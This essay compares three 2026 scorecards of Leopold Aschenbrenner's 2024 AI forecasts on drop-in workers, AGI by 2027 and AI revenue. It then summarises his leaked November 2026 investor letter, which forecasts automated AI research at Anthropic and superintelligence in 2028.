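Three writers graded the 2024 essays in 2026. Harris (2026) published *How did Leopold do?* in March, Dubach (2026) judged the evidence as of May in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, and Edison (2026) published *A Two-Year Scorecard* in June.

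| Forecast | Harris | Dubach | Edison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-in worker | Not here yet, deadline not passed | No grade | No separate grade, but a test for the end of 2026 |
| AGI by 2027 | Unresolved | Open | Open |
| Abilities of models | Broadly as forecast on benchmarks | Well supported | On track |
| AI revenue | Behind: $60 billion at most, against $100 billion forecast for mid-2026 | Google short of $100 billion | Behind |

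AI did much of the grading in two of the three scorecards. Harris says that Claude did the substantive analysis, with two rounds of criticism by Google's Gemini, and that he supplied the prompts and the framing. Edison used Claude to gather evidence and estimates that AI generated more than 30% of the text. Both scorecards therefore rest largely on the judgement of a model whose own abilities were among the things under review. Edison also borrows Harris's revenue estimate and his remark that the "shocking leap" in ability never felt like one, so their agreement on those points adds little evidence.

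The sharpest disagreement is over how much foresight the essays showed. Dubach gives Aschenbrenner high marks for predicting reasoning models before any were on sale, and argues that longer thinking was not yet the consensus inside the labs. But Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until that spring, and o1 came out three months after his essays. He probably knew more about this fix than about the others, so its success is weaker evidence that the rest will follow. Dubach also thinks gains from reinforcement learning complicate the sum of five OOMs, while Edison grades the same scaling forecast as on track, relying on the June 2025 audit of the OOM count.

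Harris credits Aschenbrenner with predicting the trouble companies have had in integrating AI. That prediction deserves only a little credit, since companies have nearly always had trouble installing new business software. The more distinctive half of his prediction, the jump that follows, hasn't been tested. The grades of his revenue forecast quickly became outdated. The sevenfold growth in Phoenix's report implies that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning more than $100 billion a year by November, so revenue seems to have reached Aschenbrenner's figure months later than he predicted.

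Edison's scorecard is the most useful for checking the drop-in worker forecast because it fixes the tests in advance. Aschenbrenner also predicted that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. Edison grades this prediction as on track but promises to change the grade to "wrong" if, at the end of 2026, the best models still can't complete most representative entry-level office tasks from start to finish without a person correcting their work. That deadline is weeks away. The available evaluations suggest that models will fail this test, although none of them matches its criterion. Epoch AI's standard is higher than entry level, and the OSWorld 2.0 tasks are not a representative sample of office work.

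The test for AGI by 2027 is much looser. Edison will grade the forecast wrong if no system has automated "a meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028, and has asked readers to help define "meaningful". Arguably, Claude's 26% already passes. Aschenbrenner defined AGI as a system that could do the whole job, so the forecast could pass Edison's test and still fall far short of Aschenbrenner's definition.

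### Aschenbrenner's forecast in November 2026

Aschenbrenner has not backed away from the date. His hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, sent investors a letter of more than 160 pages dated 24 November 2026. It soon leaked, and most accounts of it are second-hand. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, notes that The Next Web had not independently reviewed it. The reports by Dina, Faisal and Phoenix give this schedule:

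| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| June 2027 | Claude fully automates half of Anthropic's research and development |
| November 2027 | Claude fully automates 95% of it |
| End of 2027 | An automated AI researcher that surpasses people |
| 2028 | Superintelligence |

The accounts differ on how firm the last line of the schedule is. Dina reports that Aschenbrenner told investors superintelligence will arrive in 2028, while Faisal writes that he finds the year plausible but the timing highly uncertain. The step from half to 95% in five months is the most demanding part of the schedule. The last few per cent of a job usually include the tasks that have resisted automation so far, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, and Epoch AI found those skills weakest.

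The reasoning behind the date has also changed. In 2024 he expected larger training runs, better algorithms and unhobbling to produce the automated researcher, which would then speed up research. In the letter, he says the speed-up has already begun. He estimates that progress is 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before and expects about three years' worth in 2027, with a modelled range of two to six. His evidence includes METR's finding on Anthropic and a count of 19 hours of agent work for every hour a human researcher works. If this speed-up produced an automated researcher by 2027, his date would be right, but that would not show that fixes to existing models were responsible.

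Other forecasters' timelines have moved closer to his. Edison's June comparison listed Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, as giving about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected it within two to three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's assessment to mean that AI able to improve itself without people may be less than a year away, on a naive extrapolation.

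Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in the forecast. Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding and has gained about 14.8-fold, according to Phoenix. The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 after its bets on AI shares, made with borrowed money, went wrong in July, but it was up 88.5% for the year through September. The loss shows that he managed risk badly, but it is not evidence about what models can do. The automation schedule has a more basic weakness. According to Phoenix, he acknowledges in the letter that the curve behind Claude's dates is an assumption and not a fit to data.
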